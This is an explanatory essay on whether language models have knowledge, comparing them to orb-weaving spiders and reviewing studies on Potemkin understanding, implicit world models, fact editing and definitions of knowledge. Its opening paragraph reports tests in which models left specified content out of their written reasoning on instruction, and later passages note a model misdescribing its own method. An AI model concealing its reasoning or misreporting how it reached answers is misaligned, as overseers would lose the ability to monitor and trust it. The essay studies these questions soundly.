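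凤凰网科技 reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. This shows that a model can reason one way and write another when instructed to, but not how often models do so without being asked.

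### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

In the experiments so far, the models' answers were right but their reasons were doubtful. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for the opposite, correct explanations alongside wrong answers. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

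"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few exam questions can test whether students understand a concept because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways. A student who answers those questions correctly will seldom go badly wrong elsewhere. If a model can make mistakes that no student would, the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly replied that the word did not rhyme.

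The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example, or edit one. Counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rate was 0.55 for identifying examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

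Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the error rate for sorting so that guessing between yes and no would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means mistakes on a little over a quarter of the examples. That is a lot for a model that has just given the right definition, but it is well under half.

Some of the failures may also come from the way language models take in text, in chunks that often hide individual letters and sounds. This makes rhymes and syllables harder for them than for us, so a model might understand rhyme and still misjudge one, as a deaf poet might. It can't explain mistakes about game theory, though. People are also less consistent than the argument about exams assumes, since many of us could define a sonnet but would write one badly.

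In another experiment, the researchers asked models to produce an example of a concept and later asked the same models whether the example fit the concept. This makes it matter less who decides the right answer, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. All the models contradicted themselves sometimes, but the amount varied greatly. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a newer kind of model, were among the most consistent.

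A later experiment by Chacón Sartori found a related gap in tasks that needed no human judge to decide what counted as success. In one task, a model tried to make programs run faster by choosing instructions for a compiler, the software that translates code for the machine. In the other, it tried to improve a neural network's training by changing settings such as the learning rate. Each trial had ten rounds, and in each the model had to state a hypothesis and act on it.

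| Task | Options available | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 12 | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 24 | 60% | 90% |

In one of the training runs, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the process unstable. It then chose a standard remedy, limiting the size of each correction, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17. The measurements the model received showed the instability quite directly, but they did not show which of the 24 settings would fix it.

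The other task had the opposite result. In one run, the model proposed speeding up a program by reducing cache misses, which happen when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed flat. The best improvement was only about 1.3%, so an action counted as successful could have a very small effect.

The model may have chosen the instruction because of its hypothesis about the cache, even though the hypothesis was wrong. Its stated reason would then be its real one, just as a medieval doctor who recommended fresh air to drive off evil vapours acted on a real reason and a false theory. The experiment cannot distinguish this possibility from what happened in Claude's addition, where the stated method played no part. A researcher would have to change the model's hypothesis and see whether its action changed too.

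Two tasks are also not enough to show why the pattern reversed. Chacón Sartori suggests that the pattern depends on how much the model can observe, but the tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of options and the amount of reliable advice about them in the training text. The 61-point difference between the two gaps has a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, so its size is very uncertain. The experiment does show that explanation and action still did not match in some models later than the self-contradicting ones of early 2025.

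### Directions without a map

Researchers can look for understanding in a model's explanations. They can also ignore what the model writes about itself and test whether its correct outputs depend on an accurate representation of the subject, much as experimenters cut threads to find out what a spider relies on.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models never saw a map. Given a start and a destination, the best of them produced legal routes nearly every time, but this did not show that they had worked out the street plan.

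The researchers then forced detours by replacing the model's chosen turn at random points with a different legal one, as if a road were closed, and letting the model carry on from there. With detours at only 1% of turns, the share of legal routes from one model fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. A person who knew the city's map would have little trouble getting around so few closures.

The researchers also tested more directly whether the models kept track of a car's position. Two journeys that have reached the same junction and have the same destination can continue in the same ways, however the cars got there. A model that tracks position should therefore treat the two journeys alike, but the models often did not. The map the researchers drew from the models' directions contained streets that do not exist, some crossing other streets at impossible angles.

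A model trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because it had seen many more unusual places to continue from. The weakness therefore came at least partly from the training material. The networks were small and had learned only directions, so the result is weak evidence of whether a large current model could find its way around Manhattan. The method has lasting value because it shows that a model with a badly wrong map can still give nearly perfect answers on ordinary journeys.

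### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues investigated whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also found anything like Newton's force. Kepler had accurately described the paths of the planets before Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance.

Researchers trained a transformer on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions extremely well. They then gave it a little further training to predict the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy to learn if the model had already organised its predictions around forces, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. The program produced a strange expression containing one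 sine inside another, and a different expression for a different sample of solar systems.

They also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received orbital data with the correct force given for a small share of the points, and had to fill in the force for the rest. Their answers did not fit Newton's law either. All three could certainly have stated the law if asked, so this looks like another case of a model failing to apply a principle it can explain.

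The small transformer's failure is easier to excuse because it was trained to predict positions, which did not require knowledge of forces. Kepler had no correct account of gravity, but it would be harsh to say that he understood nothing about planets. The further training also tested only what the model could readily learn, so the network may still have contained some usable information about the forces.

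In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues got a different result by changing how a transformer learns about orbits. They had it predict positions as continuous quantities instead of picking them from a list of separate symbols, and they trained it on slightly noisy data so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to the planet's past path, roughly as Kepler did. When the researchers also restricted it to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and quantities corresponding to Newton's forces appeared inside the network.

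## Whether the comparison supports attributing knowledge to language models

A network that predicts orbits without finding the law of gravity is in one respect like a spider that builds webs without knowing why they catch flies. It is tempting to infer from this likeness that a language model may also know things it cannot explain, or that it may have nothing better than instinct, depending on whether we think the spider knows how to build its web or does so only by instinct.

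### From animals to machines

In a well-known comparison from *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that people know how to talk in much the same sense as spiders know how to spin webs. No spider genius invented web-spinning, and no spider needs lessons in it. Spiders have brains that "give them the urge to spin and the competence to succeed". GATE Overflow's *Cat 2015 question 2* reprints the passage as exam material. Pinker's comparison is about people, and the philosophers and scientists discussed below, who disagree about what language models know, do not use spiders as their example.

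Pinker's comparison doesn't carry over easily to language models. He emphasises how much of language develops without instruction, whereas a model starts with random numbers and needs far more words than any child hears.

A more general argument from animals to machines might go as follows.

1. An orb weaver knows how to build a web, although it cannot give reasons for anything it does.
2. So knowledge does not require the ability to give reasons.
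3. A language model reliably gives correct answers, although the reasons it states may not be its real ones.
4. So a language model knows the answers it gives.

Philosophers dispute whether knowledge requires reasons, but even if it doesn't, it would not follow that language models have knowledge. A model's lack of reasons would not show that it lacks knowledge, but something else still might.

The argument also switches from knowing how to do something to knowing that something is true. A spider could know how to build a web without knowing any facts, but people who say that models know things usually mean facts, such as which country lies south of Rwanda. The opposite argument, that models know nothing because spiders work by instinct, has similar problems.

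Looking for something that spiders and models both have seems more promising than looking for something they both lack. Antikythera's *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes flexibility and a capacity for learning as marks that distinguish cognition from adaptations that produce inflexible, automatic responses. Orb weavers do better on this test than their reputation suggests. They adjust immediately to cramped frames, and the places where they recently caught prey affect the shape of their next web. Language models are flexible across a far greater range of tasks. But rules as simple as the averaging rule in the invented example can make a system flexible, so we also need to ask what makes it flexible.

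### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Yildirim and the philosopher Paul suggest that language models have a different kind of knowledge from ours. They say a model has *instrumental knowledge* when it can give mostly true and relevant answers to a wide range of questions. People usually have *worldly knowledge*, which involves using a world model, an internal representation with the same structure as the thing it represents. A street map, for example, shares the structure of the streets it represents because its lines meet where the streets do.

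Yildirim and Paul's concept of instrumental knowledge covers more than a feel for grammar. To predict how a text continues, a model may have to infer the task, such as writing a summary after the words "In summary". A model might also translate between two languages by learning how their words and phrases correspond, with little or no grasp of what they describe.

To show that one of the two kinds of knowledge can exist without the other, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, given which words usually occur together. This would work for common phrases and fail for rarer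 ones.

This evidence comes from only two questions put to an old model. A newer model that answered both correctly might have a better grasp of balance, or it might just have learned from more text about spheres. To find out which, we would need to test it with many different wordings and shapes, or examine its internal computations.

Yildirim and Paul argue that a program that only predicts text could acquire a world model through compression. A model has too few adjustable numbers to memorise its training text, so it has to store what it needs more compactly. For example, it could predict a century of tide tables by storing how the moon and sun move. But the same text can be compressed in many ways, some of which may capture only rough patterns in the words.

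An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues shows that learning to predict can produce a world model in at least one small domain. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves in random games. The network was never given the board, but the researchers could read the state of every square from its internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match. The network therefore seems to have used its representation of the board, unlike the taxi network, which gave good directions with a badly wrong map.

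However, an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the network learned from more than a million examples. Ordinary text describes a much larger world much less thoroughly. In a 2021 study of language models trained on such text, how the models related colours correlated at only about 0.2 with how similar those colours look to people. Yildirim and Paul acknowledge that it takes "a leap of faith" to say that large models have world models. They expect most of a model's knowledge to be instrumental, with a partial grasp of the world where common tasks need one. A partial grasp could be enough for many purposes, just as a person can tell which way a spilled drink will run without working out the path of every drop.

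An orb weaver can do very little compared with a language model, so it has much less claim to instrumental knowledge. But its brain might track which way it is facing on the web, as Artiushin and colleagues' atlas suggests. If so, the spider has a small representation with the same structure as part of the world, which could be a small part of what Yildirim and Paul require for worldly knowledge.

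### Does only the user know?

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and the abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People use these tools to find their way and to calculate, so the people have the knowledge. Goddu and colleagues think that a language model is also a tool that performs our tasks and has none of its own.

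Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction is enough for an understanding of causes. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall repeat in the order green, yellow, red can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or that they would stop if someone switched it off. They think people learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference their actions make. They point out that in animal psychology, "instrumental" knowledge usually means what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, which is nearly the opposite of Yildirim and Paul's use.

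The comparison with spiders is useful here because, if a spider knows how to build its first web, know-how does not always come from learning through one's own actions. Such learning could still be required for understanding causes, which is the main concern of Goddu and colleagues.

The argument about tools is less convincing than it first appears. A shepherd uses a sheepdog for the shepherd's own purposes, but the dog may still know where the sheep are. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog, unlike a map, also has purposes of its own. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on whether models are agents, not on whether we use them as tools.

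The user also doesn't always know the answer. When Claude Fable produced its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, no person knew that the formula worked until someone checked it. Goddu and colleagues can say that nobody knew it then, just as nobody knows the sum on an abacus until somebody reads the beads. But the abacus user has moved the beads and knows why the method works. Someone who types a question into a model may not know how it reached the answer or whether the answer is right, so it seems odd to credit the user with more knowledge of the answer than the system that produced it.

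Similar doubts go back to the first chatbots built on these models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asked readers to imagine that a man called Bob and a simple chatbot both say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob means to tell someone a fact, and if that person doubted him, he could look at a map or ask a friend. The model inside the chatbot only estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argued that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. For example, a model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact, because "twinkle, twinkle little" doesn't state one.

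This is a good warning against concluding too quickly that a model believes the true sentences it produces. But we can't tell what is inside a model from a description of the task it performs. Natural selection favoured spiders only for leaving offspring, and we can't infer from this whether a spider's brain tracks the direction of the hub. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, yet it came to represent the board. Shanahan allowed that it might be right to describe future systems in terms of belief, and also distinguished the bare model from the larger system around it. That distinction matters much more now that the larger system often includes tools.

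### Tacit knowledge in a language model

Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge avoids some of these disputes because it does not require beliefs or purposes. On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule if one component inside it is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet this condition. The word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in a network when it appears in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Davies argued that if the two inputs have no exact feature in common, nothing guarantees that the same component will deal with both.

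Budding replies that requiring an exact match is too strict. Language models turn each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity can serve Davies's purpose by sending related inputs along similar paths.

Her main evidence is a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model. They first scrambled the network's activity so that the model no longer correctly completed a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Then they restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Finally, they changed one of these parts so that it linked the subject to a different answer.

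In Budding's example, the researchers edit the model in this way to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then says that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edits usually carried over to questions with different wording and left most unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, only the edited answer should have changed. Evans's example of two speakers suggests this kind of experiment, though here a deliberate change replaces the injury.

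The edits are better evidence than the argument about similar words. "Paris" and "Berlin" also have similar meanings, and a model has to treat them differently when someone asks about their landmarks. Similarity alone therefore can't ensure that each input reaches the right component, and Budding doesn't specify how similar two inputs must be.

Changing a model's answer by editing part of the network doesn't show that the fact was stored there, a problem Budding acknowledges. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the parts where the fact seemed to be. Several layers may also store the same fact, in which case there may be no single common cause.

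Even so, there is now better evidence for tacit knowledge in a language model than in an orb weaver. The main reason is that researchers can record and change everything in a model whose inner workings they can access, while nobody has managed to change one component of a spider's spacing rule and observe the effect on the web. This doesn't make the model a better candidate for knowledge in the ordinary sense, because Davies's conditions are easy to meet, as the kitchen scale example illustrates.

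### Which definition of knowledge?

Some of the disagreement about models comes from the word "know". In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked about five definitions of knowledge:

- true belief that fits with the rest of what one believes
- true belief with a justification
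- a basic state that we cannot define in terms of belief
- true belief that comes from aiming at the truth
- belief that leads to other correct and relevant predictions

In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues think this helps explain why people disagree about whether language models know anything. The survey dates from the time of GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to what either group would say about today's models. The definitions are still a problem, though, because four of the five mention belief, and it is unclear whether a spider or a model has any.

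Fierro and colleagues also criticise the common practice of crediting a model with knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. A model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and then name Hamburg when the question is worded differently. Their first definition rules this out by requiring anyone who believes a fact to believe everything that follows from it. This is far too strict for people, since anyone who knew the rules of chess would also have to know whether White can force a win. The last definition is more reasonable because it requires only the relevant consequences.

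### Evolution and training

Training keeps the changes that improve a model's predictions or rewards, much as natural selection keeps the changes that help spiders leave more offspring. Neither process needs to represent why the changes help, so Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" naturally describes both.

It is less obvious whether a model's abilities are more like instinct or learning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour depends on wiring specified by the genome rather than on clever learning during the animal's life. The human genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain, so it must contain compact rules for wiring the brain. If Zador is right, training a network from random numbers plays the role of both evolution and learning. A newly released model that answers its first question well would then be a bit like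 a spider that builds a good first web.

*Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) compares models to both human instinct and human intuition, since neither involves explicit reasoning. Intuition seems closer, because it can develop from extensive repeated experience, and the training text supplies something similar. The comparison suits a model's quick answers better than the long chains of thought that recent models write.

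The most important difference for attributing knowledge is that a language model's training text is full of explanations, including explanations of orb webs, while no spider ever encountered an explanation of why stiff radii and stretchy spirals catch flies. This strengthens the case that a model has absorbed some reasons along with the facts. It also makes a good explanation from a model weaker evidence that the model understands, because it may be repeating one that a person wrote.

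### Silk and text

A spider constantly tests its information against the web as it builds. A language model's own text plays a somewhat similar role, since each piece it produces becomes part of the input for the next. But a misplaced thread affects what the spider can touch and where it can walk, whereas a model may be able to continue a false sentence as easily as a true one.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus listens to messages between two stranded people until it can predict them well enough to impersonate one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but it fails when a good reply depends on something in the people's surroundings that it has never been able to observe. Shanahan made a similar point about early chatbots, which had no way to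 compare their words with the world.

This difference weakens the case for attributing knowledge to a model that only reads and writes, but it weakens the case much less for many current systems. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that a model can now sit inside a larger program that carries out its instructions, such as searching a database, and returns the results as new input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this larger program a harness. Whether a program written by the model crashes doesn't depend on how plausible the text around it sounds, and if it does crash, the model receives the error message and can try again.

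Feedback isn't enough for knowledge, since a thermostat has it too. A spider building a web can sense from the silk where the threads are but not how many flies they will stop, so a model that runs its code may get more direct evidence of whether its work succeeds. Lin warns against treating competence at a task as evidence of agency, so a system that keeps correcting its code doesn't necessarily want the code to work.

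### One task and many

One reason to doubt that a spider has beliefs is that it may use the position of the last loop only to place the next one. Language models are much more like Evans's man, who could use his belief about poison in many ways. The same stored fact about the Eiffel Tower can affect a model's directions, travel advice and quiz answers. This difference considerably strengthens the case for attributing knowledge to language models, especially on views such as Kornblith's and Stich's, which connect belief to how widely a system can use its information.

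However, range alone can mislead, because a model could cover a thousand tasks with a thousand separate tricks, and the sphere and the cube show how narrow a trick can be. A better test would be to change one fact in the model and check whether its answers about facts that depend on it also change. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, if researchers edit a model so that it places the footballer Lionel Messi in a different team, its answers about which league he plays in and where he lives should change where necessary. The more reliably this happens, the stronger the evidence that the model uses one piece of information in many ways.

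### No reasons and doubtful reasons

A language model gives reasons for its answers, though these may be wrong about how it reached them, while an orb weaver gives none. This is an advantage for the model on Sellars's and Brandom's views. Unlike Brandom's parrot, the model can draw conclusions from a claim and respond to objections. If knowledge only requires taking part in this exchange of reasons, models are much closer to knowledge than spiders are. But Brandom also thinks that people who make a claim take responsibility for it, and it is unclear whether a model can do that.

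We usually think that knowing something requires believing it because of a good argument, not just having one. A juror might hear conclusive evidence of a man's guilt but vote to convict only because he dislikes the man's accent. His verdict is correct and he can recite the evidence perfectly, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the man is guilty, because the evidence isn't why he believes it.

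Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, but its actual method, unlike the juror's prejudice, was a sensible way to get the answer. In Sosa's terms, it could therefore have animal knowledge of the sum, if it has beliefs at all. It would lack reflective knowledge, because its account of its own method is false. The spider also lacks reflective knowledge, though it gives no false account of how it builds its web.

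A model's stated reasons strengthen the case for attributing knowledge to it when they help produce the answer or let the model check it, but otherwise make little difference to that case. They also make us more likely to make mistakes, because a fluent explanation can persuade us that we know how the model works.

### Reading in too much and dismissing too much

Freire and colleagues call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a varied conversation had a human mind, so people naturally assume that fluent text comes from one. Experts do this too, and Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like descriptions of language models are common and becoming more so. They think that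 such descriptions are often useful but can narrow research, for example by encouraging researchers to assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language.

People can also underestimate language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of this mistake. In one, researchers conclude that a model lacks an ability when something else kept the model from showing it, as happened with gibbons that failed to pick up tools from flat ground. In the other, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", people dismiss a model's method because it differs from the human one.

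The comparison with spiders can encourage two mistakes. Someone who admires webs may conclude that any system with impressive results must know what it is doing, while someone who thinks of spiders as machines may use the word "instinct" to dismiss the model without looking inside it. We can avoid both mistakes by asking how widely a method works rather than how human it is. Claude's way of adding differs from the one taught in school, but part of it also works for the dates of journal volumes. GPT-4's way of answering the question about balance, whatever it was, stopped working when the ball was replaced with a sphere.
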